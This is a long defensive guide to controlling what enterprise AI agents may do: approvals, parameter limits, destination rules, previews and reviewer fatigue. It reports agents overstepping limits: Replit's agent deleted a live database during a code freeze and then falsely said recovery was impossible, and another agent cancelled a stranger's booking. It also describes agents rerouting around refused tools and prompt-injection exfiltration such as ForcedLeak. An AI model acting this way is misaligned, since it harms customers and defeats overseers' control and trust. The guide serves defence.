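"Always ask" means something different in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI describes it as covering reading as well as changes. A separate option exempts reading. These conversation settings don't apply to workspace agents, because OpenAI has builders set the controls for each agent. An administrator who selects "Always ask" for conversations therefore hasn't put the same check on a colleague's agent. According to OpenAI's security overview, administrators can still restrict agents by deciding which apps and actions are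 available across the workspace.

Claude Cowork's default per-task approval of write tools also applies to some tools that only read. Anthropic exempts a read-only tool only if the connector labels it as read-only. Most custom connectors, which organisations build for their own systems, lack these labels, so Cowork requires approval for every tool on them. If a retailer connects its own order system, its representatives may have to approve each type of lookup, and they may soon stop reading the requests. The obvious fix is to label the connector's read-only tools.

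But a label is only a claim by whoever wrote the connector. A tool called "get ticket" might also mark the ticket as seen, which stops the reminder to a human colleague. Before relying on a read-only label, a tester can run the tool in a test system and compare the records before and after. Giving the tool credentials that can't write is safer still, because then a wrong label does no harm.

Products also differ in how long an approval lasts. In Cowork, an approval applies to a task, while Mistral's "Always allow" covers one function for the rest of a session. Either may allow more than one call, so the approver needs to know whether approving one address change also approves the next. Mistral warns that its stop button may not help once an action has reached the other system.

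### Actions that arrive after approval

Vendors keep adding functions to their connectors, so an approver who has classified every function correctly may find a new one a month later. If the order system's vendor releases a "cancel order" function, the agent may gain access to it without anyone at the retailer having considered it.

For apps that support the control, OpenAI lets administrators enable all actions added later, enable only new read actions, or disable all new actions. Agreeing to wider permissions on the vendor's side does not by itself make the new actions available in ChatGPT. For a pilot, disabling new actions is the natural choice, since even a new read action might export the customer list. The setting does not affect actions that are already enabled. For apps without this setting, administrators can only allow or withhold the whole app.

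An action can also change after it is approved. Podala Narasimha describes a connector that passes review, then months later gets a new description with instructions for the agent to read a secret and include it in its next call. The proposed defence is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description and accepted inputs, when someone approves the tool. If the fingerprint later differs, the gateway quarantines the connector until a person reviews it. This detects changes to the description or accepted inputs, but only retesting the tool would reveal a change in behaviour that leaves both the same.

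### Limits on an action's parameters

Approving a function does not restrict the values the agent can pass to it. In Podala Narasimha's main example, an agent is allowed to change how many copies of a service are running, and it can shut the service down by using the same function to set the number to zero.

In OpenAI's products, administrators can restrict the accepted parameters across the workspace, and builders can add constraints to a single agent, such as letting it read only one document. The builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, and the software generates a rule for the builder to review. The review matters because a phrase like "small refunds only" could produce a rule with almost any limit. The constraints apply only to requests, so an agent barred from searching email for the word "confidential" can still retrieve a message containing it through a different search.

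The retailer's $50 refund needs a limit on each order as well as on each call. Let *r* be the refund that the agent requests, and *R* the total it has already refunded on the same order. The rule is then:

*r* ≤ 50 and *R* + *r* ≤ 50

Once the agent has refunded $30, it can refund only $20 more. The system that enforces the rule has to check and update *R* in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests for $30 arrive together, the system could check both while *R* is still zero and approve $60 in refunds.

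Even the combined rule limits only the loss on each order. If the agent handles 300 orders in a day and a faulty instruction makes it refund all of them, the retailer loses up to 300 × $50 = $15,000. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop the agent after 20 refunds of $50. The retailer can base this limit on what its representatives normally refund in a day, with some room for days with more refunds than usual. The person reviewing the case still has to decide whether the customer deserves the refund.

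### Approving the effect instead of the tool

Suppose refunds above $50 need a supervisor's approval, and a customer asks for $120. The agent could refund $50, add $40 of store credit and send a free replacement worth $30. The customer would then have received $120 in value without a supervisor seeing the case. An attacker might engineer this, but it can also happen without one, because the model may select the credit tool as another way to complete the task after the refund tool returns a refusal.

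Tallam calls this approval evasion and traces it to rules that name a particular action. Under the proposed alternative, the organisation defines the effects it cares about, such as paying out value or sending information outside, and records which effects each tool can have. It then requires approval for the effect, so that every tool that can produce it triggers the same request. The argument also applies beyond refunds. For example, a rule about sending external email misses a calendar invitation to an outside guest, which delivers the meeting's details just as an email would.

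This approach depends on the list of effects being complete. Someone has to examine every tool, including those that vendors add later, and a tool with no recorded effects should need approval until someone classifies it. A tool's effect may also depend on its parameters. For example, an invitation to a colleague sends nothing outside the organisation. Classification helps little with very general tools. A tool that runs any database command can have almost every effect on the list, so the organisation would do better to replace it with narrower ones.

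Approval requests also interrupt the service. In Tallam's support example, the agent refers any payout of value to a person, whichever tool it uses, and Tallam acknowledges that too many such requests would spoil the service. The retailer could instead keep the $50 threshold and define *R* as the total value of everything the customer has received for the order: refunds, credit, vouchers and free goods. The agent could then settle small complaints alone, and splitting a large payout into smaller ones would not avoid the threshold.

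A rule based on effects determines when an agent needs approval, but each approval can be narrower than the rule. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact tool call and gives it an expiry time, so a supervisor's approval of a $120 refund cannot be used to issue a $120 credit the next day.

The case for approving actions by their effects so far rests on logic. Tallam tested the core of a policy engine, which restricted delegated authority correctly in every trial and reached decisions in microseconds. Tallam left testing the full system with a live agent to future work, so the results don't show how often agents would find a route that the list of effects had missed.

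### Telling an agent to stop, and making it unable to act

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, where people can create software by describing it to an agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software.

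According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that wiped 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then stated that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent's widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked" is itself model output and poor evidence of the cause.

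Lemkin and Replit both attribute the deletion to the app using one database for development and live data, which Lemkin says he had not realised. The agent needed write access to the development database, so it also had write access to the live records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and announced that the company was separating the development and live databases.

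The retailer would face the same choice if it wanted to suspend refunds for a weekend because of a pricing error. It could add "no refunds until Monday" to the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably comply. Or it could remove refunds from the approved scope and withdraw the service account's permission to pay them. The second method works even if the agent does not follow its instructions, and staff can test it by requesting a refund and checking that the payment system rejects it.

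Replit first released the separate databases in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It also made the two databases easier for users to tell apart and gave the agent access to the company's documentation, according to its *August 1, 2025* (2025) release notes. Having that access earlier might have prevented the false statement about recovery. Replit also announced Plan Mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without it changing any code, according to a copy of the company's blog on PulseAugur.

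According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When a user publishes an update, structural changes to the development database can reach the live one only after the user approves them. Replit flags changes that could remove data and offers a temporary copy of the live app for testing them.

That leaves the user's approval as the last protection against a bad structural change. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the data in that column is lost. The restriction covers the database that Replit manages, but an app can also use an outside database through credentials stored with the project, and the app's owner has to limit those credentials separately. SaaStr still saw the code freeze as a problem, because a planning mode lets the user avoid changes only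 until normal work resumes, when the agent can make them again.

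## Approving destinations: where results may go

Separating live data from development data, as Replit did, protects records from unwanted changes. But sending a copy of a record to the wrong person can also cause harm, even if the record itself is unchanged.

Someone writes to the retailer from an unfamiliar email address, gives a customer's name and order number, and asks for her order history. The agent uses the representative's account, which is allowed to open the order, and replying is an approved action, so a check on identity and action alone would let the reply through. If the sender is the customer's former partner, an accurate reply would give him her new home address. The retailer's scope blocks the reply because it permits replies only to the customer's verified email address.

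### Six kinds of destination

Before approving a destination, the approver needs to know who can read the output there, who can pass it on and whether anyone can get it back. The usual answers are below, though each product's settings can change them.

| Destination | Who can read the output | Who can pass it on | Can staff recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | Anyone whose role opens that record, now or later | Those readers, and any automation that copies the field | They can correct the record, but exports and old versions may remain |
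| A named recipient | The recipient and anyone else with access to the mailbox | The recipient | Not reliably once it leaves the company's mail system |
| A channel whose membership changes | Current members, and often later ones who scroll back | Any member | They can delete the post, but not what people have read or copied |
| A shared file | Everyone with access, which may mean everyone who has the link | Anyone who can download it | They can withdraw access, but not downloaded copies |
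| An outside web service | Its operator, and whoever the operator admits | The operator | They can only ask the operator to delete it |
| Another agent | The people who use that agent or read its logs | The agent, through every tool it has | Rarely, because it may already have acted on the information |

A record can be seen by more people than its name suggests. An "order note" might appear only on the representative's screen or also print on the packing slip. The approver can find out by adding a harmless note to a test order and viewing the order as a customer and as a warehouse worker. A named recipient needs a similar check, because an address that looks like one person's may be a mailing list with outside members.

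Removing someone's access to a shared file can take time to take full effect. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes "sync apps", which copy a company's files into an encrypted index so that ChatGPT can search them. The index updates its permissions every hour. If a manager removes a colleague's access to a file at 10:05, ChatGPT may still show that colleague the file's contents for most of the next hour.

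An agent also sends data out when it appears only to be reading. To find a missing parcel, it has to give the courier's system a tracking number, and it might add the customer's name and address. A web search discloses its search terms. According to OpenAI, a connected app receives only the information in each request, but the model decides what to put there. OpenAI also advises organisations to treat any data they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally. The retailer's entry for a parcel lookup should therefore name the courier as a destination and restrict the request to the tracking number.

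When results go to another agent, the approver also has to check where that agent can send them. If the support agent passes a complaint to a purchasing agent that can email suppliers, the complaint can reach the suppliers. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend strict boundaries and controls at each handoff. A single agent working in two applications can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude might analyse figures in Excel and move a chart into a PowerPoint presentation without an explicit instruction to transfer it. The chart would then go to anyone who receives the presentation, such as a supplier.

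### Hidden instructions that send data outward

A prompt injection can use a permitted action to send data out. Suppose a representative asks the agent to summarise a complaint, and an attachment contains an instruction to collect similar customers' phone numbers and email them to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the mail system receives an ordinary request with valid credentials and has no basis for rejecting it.

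According to Anthropic, running the agent on an isolated machine does not prevent this, because the agent can still read and send data through the user's connected email account, browser and apps. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise hidden instructions and scans incoming content for them, but says some risk remains.

Product settings can leave outgoing messages with less protection than deletions. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews actions for safety before running them, but the review skips connector tools the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks them as destructive. Sending an email destroys nothing, so an email tool on that setting could run without human or automated review. Keeping Cowork's default of approval for each task avoids this.

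Salesforce had to fix this kind of weakness in Agentforce, its product for running agents on a company's customer data. Researchers at Noma Security found a flaw, known as ForcedLeak, that could have let attackers steal customer data using hidden instructions. It had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025, acknowledged it three days later and deployed a fix on 8 September, before the flaw became public on 25 September.

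Salesforce already had a list of permitted web addresses, but one of the domains on it had expired. An outsider could have registered that domain and taken over a destination Salesforce still trusted. The company secured the domain again and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list for Agentforce. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Any of those domains can also expire, so the retailer should make someone responsible for confirming, at each renewal of the scope, that the same company still controls each one.

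Enforcing the list did not prevent a later set of Agentforce weaknesses, named SalesBleed, from exposing customer data by another technical route (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes similar trouble at Microsoft. Cato AI Labs published those flaws on 3 December 2026, after Microsoft had patched them between September and November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but an attack would not have required the employee to click a link or approve an action, so an approval step for emails would not have stopped it.

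### Limiting who can receive a message

The parameter limits in OpenAI's products can also restrict destinations. Connector Action Constraints, which apply to a single agent, let a builder restrict an email tool to addresses at the company's own domain. If hidden instructions lead the model to address a message to an outsider, the connector does not send it. Limits that every agent must observe belong in Parameter Constraints, which apply across the workspace, so that they don't depend on each builder remembering to add them.

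Administrators can also restrict file sharing to an approved domain or limit a code tool to the company's own repositories. The model receives the constraint before it attempts the action, so ChatGPT can explain the limit and help the user rephrase the request. This is more convenient for the user than an unexplained failure, and it may make the agent less likely to try another way to do the same thing.

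These constraints do not filter what a connector returns, so an email search may still bring back a staff complaint that nobody meant the agent to read. The domain rule stops the agent from emailing the complaint to outsiders, but the agent can still send it to anyone on the company's staff. To keep the complaint out of the model's input, the retailer has to narrow the mailbox or the account's permissions.

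A domain rule works for the retailer's internal reports, since every proper recipient has a company address, but it can't control replies to customers, whose addresses are at hundreds of different domains. For those, the retailer can use a reply tool that looks up the verified address from the order number, just as the refund tool finds the original card, so that hidden instructions can't change the address.

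The wording of the rule needs testing too. OpenAI's example limits the "to" field, but an email tool may also have cc and bcc fields. A rule that accepts any address *containing* the company's domain would also accept a longer domain registered by an attacker. The tester should try both the copy fields and a longer domain, then check the outside mailbox, because the agent's statement that it sent nothing is weak evidence.

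Employees can also take company data outside the workspace where these limits apply, for example by connecting SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, to a personal ChatGPT account. If an organisation claims its email domain with OpenAI, OpenAI will reject that connection. The controls on custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT also do not directly govern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a developer's computer, so a developer who connects the retailer's mail server to Codex needs separate limits.

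None of these rules covers the content of a message to a permitted recipient. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend data loss prevention tuned to how agents behave, which scans outgoing material for data such as card numbers. They also suggest human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as in outbound network traffic. Scanning works best on data with a fixed format. If only one customer in a small village bought a wheelchair, a sentence mentioning the village and the purchase identifies her, but a scanner would normally miss it. The retailer still needs a person to read free text like that.

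### Limiting network access

Cowork's network permissions control which internet domains it may contact, but Anthropic lists several things Claude does online that they don't cover.

| Route | Do network permissions apply? | What limits it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude runs | Yes | |
| Web fetch, which retrieves a page | No | It can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared |
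| Web search | No | An owner can turn it off for the organisation |
| Connectors | No | Role permissions, approvals and the connected account's own rights |
| Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser | No | An owner can turn it off, and it blocks high-risk sites |

Suppose the retailer's network permissions allow only its own domain and the courier's. Code that Claude writes then can't upload the customer list to a file-sharing site. But if an employee has connected an account at that site, Claude can upload the list through the connector, because the network permissions don't apply to it. The retailer would have to block the connector as well.

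Cowork applies network settings when a session starts, so later changes do not affect open sessions. If the courier reports a break-in at 10:00 and the retailer removes its domain at 10:05, a session that began at 9:00 still allows it. In an emergency, staff need to end open sessions as well as change the setting.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about web fetch. In June 2026, the *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described web fetches as subject to the organisation's network settings, while Anthropic's help pages from November exempt them. The June page concerns Cowork on an employee's own device, and the November pages also cover sessions on Anthropic's servers, which may explain the difference. The retailer can check its own installation by putting a test page on a website it owns, leaving that site off the permitted list, and asking Claude to fetch the page in a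 new session. The website's log will show whether the request arrived.

A limit that everyone assumes is in place is worth testing this way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached three real organisations' systems during evaluations that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

The same method works for every route on the list. The tester creates a fictitious customer whose record contains an unusual phrase, then asks the agent to send that record outside by email, calendar invitation, shared file, web request and code. If the phrase appears in any outside account, that route is open. The test should also cover log exports, which can contain customer data. According to Anthropic, when administrators set an allowlist for Cowork on desktop computers, the app does not apply it to the address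 that receives its logs. The company's firewall must still permit that address.

### When an outsider joins the channel

The first version of the retailer's scope, in force from 2 to 27 November, lets the service account post a weekly summary in the internal support channel. On Friday 6 November, the agent posts a summary that names several customers and describes their complaints. On Wednesday 11 November, a team leader adds a contractor from a call-centre firm to the channel. The contractor will answer phones over Christmas. The next summary is due on Friday 13 November.

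An employee of another company can now read the result, even though nobody has edited the agent or its scope. The identity, the action and the channel's name are also the same as the week before. If the messaging service shows new members the channel's earlier posts, as many do, that employee can also read what was posted before they joined.

| Rule | Does it keep the contractor from the summary of 13 November? | Does it keep her from the summary of 6 November? |
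|---|---|---|
| The approved scope names the channel | No, the channel is the same | No |
| A network allowlist | No, the messaging service is still a permitted address | No |
| The approver checked the members on 2 November | No, she joined later | No |
| Before each post, every member must have a company email address | Only if contractors do not receive one | No |
| Before each post, every member must be an employee | Yes | No |
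| Only employees may join the channel | Yes | Yes |

The check on 2 November was correct at the time, but the facts later changed. The cached authorisations that ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about fail for the same reason. Repeating the check before each post solves this for new summaries. The gateway gets the current member list from the messaging service, compares it with the staff directory and holds the summary if anyone is not an employee. An email address doesn't reliably show whether someone is an employee, because many companies give contractors an ordinary company address.

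Even a check before every post cannot protect the summary of 6 November. Let *A* be the people who may read the summaries and *M*(*s*) the channel's members at time *s*. Before posting at time *t*, the gateway can check that everyone in *M*(*t*) belongs to *A*. But if the post stays up until time *T*, the people who can read it are:

*R* = all members of *M*(*s*) at any time *s* from *t* to *T*

The gateway's check covers only the first moment of that period, so the retailer also needs a rule about who may join, or it has to delete old summaries before it admits someone new. The rule about joining is stronger, but it works only if the messaging service can enforce it and administrators don't make exceptions. If the gateway also kept checking before each post, it would catch an exception by the following Friday.

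The scope should record this as part of the destination. Instead of "internal support channel", the entry could give the channel's permanent identifier, limit membership to customer support employees and name the head of customer support as the person who admits members. It should also state what happens when the check fails. Emailing the summary to the head of customer support would send it to a destination that nobody has approved. If the scope allows it, the gateway can instead notify her that an outsider has joined, without including the summary.

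If the contractor has a good reason to know what customers are complaining about, the retailer can approve a second summary, without names or order numbers, for a channel she can read, and treat it as an expansion.

Moving the summary elsewhere would not be enough if the channel also contains an agent that answers questions, because the contractor could call that agent and use its shared connections. OpenAI says its workspace agents also keep a separate memory for each Slack channel, so she might learn something that a colleague told the agent weeks before she arrived. Before admitting her, the head of customer support should check both the agent's memory and the channel's earlier posts.

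## What a reviewer must see before an action runs

If the retailer's agent refunds $38 to the original card but picks the wrong order, the gateway has no rule to stop it. If the action needs approval, the reviewer may catch the mistake, but only if the screen shows what the action will do.

### From the agent's summary to a preview

Suppose a customer, Maria Keller, reports a broken lamp. The agent writes "I'll refund Maria $38 for the lamp" and asks a supervisor to approve. The sentence and the tool call are separate model outputs, and they may not match. The call could contain another order's number or an amount of $48.

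A preview shows the reviewer the exact change before it happens. To produce it, software outside the model holds the call, reads its parameters and looks up the records it will affect. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes part of this process for agents that write code. The system scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses if it finds one, so the approval request reflects the tools the agent is about to use. But scanning for tool names doesn't show how often each call will run, and a line that refunds one order may be inside a loop that runs 300 times.

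A reviewer needs to see an action's effects as well as the raw call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

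### A refund with every field filled in

Maria paid $126 for her order, and the retailer has already refunded $10 because it arrived late. The supervisor should see something like this:

| Field | What the supervisor sees | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Dana Ortiz, support representative, case 4410 | The authenticated session |
| Identity | Refund service account | The credentials for the call |
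| Exact parameters | Order 58213; $38.00; return item to stock: yes | The suspended call |
| Destination | Original card, ending 4417 | The payment record |
| Current and proposed values | Refunded on this order: $10.00 → $48.00. Net paid: $116.00 → $78.00 | The order and payment systems |
| Records affected | 4: payment, order, stock entry, loyalty account | The same systems |
| Side effects | Emails a receipt; removes 38 loyalty points; raises lamp stock from 6 to 7 | The same systems, and earlier tests of the tool |
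| Can staff reverse it? | No, they would have to ask Maria to pay again | The action's entry in the approved scope |

The amount and the card are correct, but the refund tool returns items to stock by default, which the agent's sentence did not mention. If the supervisor approves the call, the shop will offer a broken lamp for sale.

The supervisor could reject the refund or correct that one parameter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers both simple confirmation and a mode that lets a person change the parameters first. After a correction, the gateway should prepare a new preview because the changed call may have different effects.

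A reviewer also needs to see the running total of past actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes an approval screen that lists past actions by time from one that uses the same facts to show their cumulative effect. A supervisor could overlook last week's $10 refund in a long log but would be unlikely to miss "$48 of the $50 limit" on the screen.

The agent's reason for the refund should appear below these fields, labelled as the agent's own account, because a persuasive reason can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, never receives the agent's messages, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A supervisor still needs to know why Maria wants the money, and can check the agent's reason against her message and photograph.

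The retailer will probably have to design this display itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares software for running agents and finds that every product with structured arguments leaves the display to the developer.

### Effects on other people

The preview should include people who had no part in the request, as a case in Australia shows. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which relays an ABC News report of 10 August 2026, describes a user named Andrew who was running Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. He was fourth on the waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew to third.

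He told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The booking system checked whether a user was allowed to add someone to a list, but didn't check permissions for cancellations. The person removed could only rejoin at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have told them.

The Next Web puts the cancellation before Andrew's question, as part of the agent's tests of the system, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after his request. In a notice on 11 August, ASD (2026) pointed out that Andrew had not explicitly approved the cancellation. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may involve other users or outside services.

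A summary such as "move Andrew up the waitlist" would have sounded harmless. A preview of the call would have shown "cancel another customer's reservation", and that this customer would lose their first-place spot and the agent could not restore it. If the cancellation was a test, the preview would have helped only if test calls needed approval too, because testing a write action on a live system carries it out.

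The retailer's gateway can flag any affected record that belongs to someone other than the customer in the case. This matters for replacements as well as refunds. If the agent is about to send Maria the last lamp in stock, and the shop had reserved it for another customer, the preview should name that customer's order. This check will miss less direct effects, such as moving everyone else down a queue, so testers need to add those to the tool's list of side effects.

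### Changes to many records

Reviewers need a different view when one request changes hundreds of records. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) describes a plugin that lets administrators change groups, permissions and spending limits through conversation. The plugin works within the administrator's existing permissions, and administrators can review actions with broader impact before it applies them. Afterwards, they can see what they requested, whether it completed and what changed.

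Suppose the retailer's administrator asks an agent to give the 60 members of the Christmas staff group access to the order connector. A useful preview would show the number of people affected and the change they share, then list the exceptions, such as eight contractors and two people who already have wider access through another role. This would be less tedious to review than 60 separate approvals and more informative than a single line such as "update group permissions". The administrator could remove the contractors before applying the change to the other 52.

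The plugin can also grant feature access automatically when a request meets preset criteria, and send the exceptions to a reviewer. Those criteria deserve at least as careful a review as any single request, because the plugin uses them to approve many requests that nobody will read.

### Suspending, approving and running the call

A preview protects the retailer only if the call that runs is the one the supervisor saw. Podala Narasimha sets out a sequence for this, using an agent that wants to restart a failing checkout service:

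1. The gateway finds that the restart needs approval and suspends the call.
2. An engineer sees the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, in which the receiving system works out what would change without saving it. The display shows the difference between the current and proposed states.
3. If the engineer approves, the gateway ties the approval to a hash, or fingerprint, of the tool and its arguments and gives it an expiry time.
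4. The gateway forwards the call, and Kubernetes checks the permissions again before applying it.

Let *c* be the approved call, *c′* the call that later arrives for execution, *H* the hash function and *e* the expiry time. At time *t*, the gateway runs *c′* only if:

*H*(*c′*) = *H*(*c*) and *t* < *e*

If anyone changes the order number from 58213 to 58231, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the call. Without this binding, the supervisor would only be approving that the agent continue, not the specific refund. The agent might read another message while it waits, rewrite the call and refund a different order.

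According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers, rejects a resumed run if its arguments have changed, while some other products run whatever arguments are stored when the run resumes. In five cases, an approved action could run twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state, because the approval had no expiry or single-use number of its own. These results cover the approval features as documented, and developers can add stronger checks.

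*Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for authorising agents' actions, issues a one-use permit for an exact call. The call uses up the permit even if the tool fails. Suppose the connection drops just after the agent requests Maria's refund. The payment system may or may not have paid her, and if the permit were still valid, the agent could try again and might pay her twice. Because the permit is used up, a supervisor has to check the payment system before approving another attempt. The drawback is that some refunds that did fail will need a second approval.

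### When the record changes in the meantime

A hash of the tool and its arguments doesn't cover the record that the call will change. Suppose a supervisor approves an agent's call at 10:00 to change a delivery address from Elm Street to Oak Street. At 10:04 the customer phones to ask for Hill Road instead, and a representative enters that address. When the agent's call runs at 10:06, its arguments match the approved ones and the approval is still valid, so the parcel goes to Oak Street.

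To prevent this, the approval can include the record's version number. If the supervisor saw version 17 and the phone call created version 18, the order system rejects the agent's change and the gateway prepares a new preview. The order system has to compare the version and save the change in one step. If the gateway checks the version first and then sends the change, someone can edit the order in between.

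Destinations can change in the same way. The retailer's reply tool uses the order number to look up the customer's verified email address, so the address isn't one of the tool's arguments. If the address changes after approval, the hash stays the same and the reply goes to an address the supervisor never saw. The approval should also cover the address the tool found and the account it will use.

A shorter expiry leaves less time for such changes, but more approvals will lapse before the agent uses them. Fifteen minutes might suit a refund the agent can pay at once. A scheduled message may need longer, in which case the gateway should recheck the record and address just before sending it.

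### When the system offers no dry run

Many applications can't calculate a change without making it. The gateway can still read the current record and work out the proposed values itself. For Maria's refund, it would add $38 to the $10 already refunded. But it would include the returned stock only if someone had coded that rule.

A tester can find such side effects by issuing refunds in a test copy of the system, then checking every record that changed and every message sent. The preview should list these effects and the version of the tool that produced them, since an update may add another. Even a real dry run can miss an effect, for instance when a separate program reacts only after an order is saved.

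If the application has drafts, the agent can prepare one and a person can complete it. Similarly, an agent that works by clicking on a screen can fill in the refund form and stop at the confirmation page, where the supervisor checks the form and submits it.

Sometimes nobody can predict what an action will change, for example when it runs a script whose behaviour depends on data it will download. The preview should then show "unknown" in the relevant field, because a reviewer could read a blank as "none". If the action is irreversible, a person should keep doing the work until the retailer can test the effects. If it is reversible, the retailer could let the agent change a single record and have someone inspect the result before allowing more.

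### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Even a good preview only helps if the reviewer reads it. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they do object when asked to approve something larger.

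A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

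The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, may account for some of the rest, but the study didn't separate the two effects. The vendor ran the study itself. The testers also had no real project to lose, so a payments supervisor might do better.

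*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Participants who decided on requests as they arose approved 40.3% of the prompts for overreaching actions. That is a better result than in Anthropic's study, though the tasks and number of prompts differed. Participants who first wrote four rules for the agent approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about. This comparison can't show that writing rules made people less careful, because their rules also determined which actions they saw. Still, in an analysis of the first 94 participants, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall. The retailer shouldn't expect representatives to write good rules unaided.

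People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, The Decoder reported. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeded 40% among users with about 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to monitor the agent and interrupt it when needed, instead of approving some actions in advance. That can work for an hour-long coding task, but a refund goes through before anyone can interrupt it.

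The retailer can test how well its supervisors review actions by occasionally showing them a preview with an obvious error, such as a refund for an unpaid order. The call attached to each test preview can't run. Supervisors should know that these tests happen, but not when. If they miss most of the errors, their approvals provide little protection.

### How many approvals fit in a day

Suppose the agent produces 400 approval requests a day and a supervisor needs 90 seconds to read each preview and check the case:

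400 × 90 seconds = 36,000 seconds = 10 hours

If the supervisors together have four hours a day for reviews, they have 36 seconds per request. At the full 90 seconds each, they can handle only 160 requests, and the other 240 need more staff or another form of control. Staffing for the daily average would also leave too few reviewers at busy times. If half the requests arrive within two hours, reviewing them takes five hours of work, so the retailer needs three reviewers during that period to keep the queue from growing.

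*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In its example, a reviewer who has reached the three-hundredth request, unlike one who receives only five, is likely to approve a malicious action out of habit, even though a stricter approval rule sent it for review.

The retailer should therefore require approval only for actions where a reviewer can add something, such as an apology that promises compensation. A reviewer has little to judge in a delivery confirmation that the gateway builds from a fixed template and the courier's status. If such messages make up 240 of the 400 requests, exempting them from review reduces the work to the four hours available.

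### Approving each action or supervising outcomes

Anthropic responded to these results by letting software make most of the decisions while the user mainly supervises the outcome. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions that narrow permission rules don't already cover. If it classifies an action as dangerous, it blocks it, and Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions.

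Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

How often auto mode misses a dangerous action depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or acceptable risk was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, the end-to-end miss rate was 81.0%, according to *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Anthropic's own tests produced much lower figures:

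| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the check | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues | 81% |

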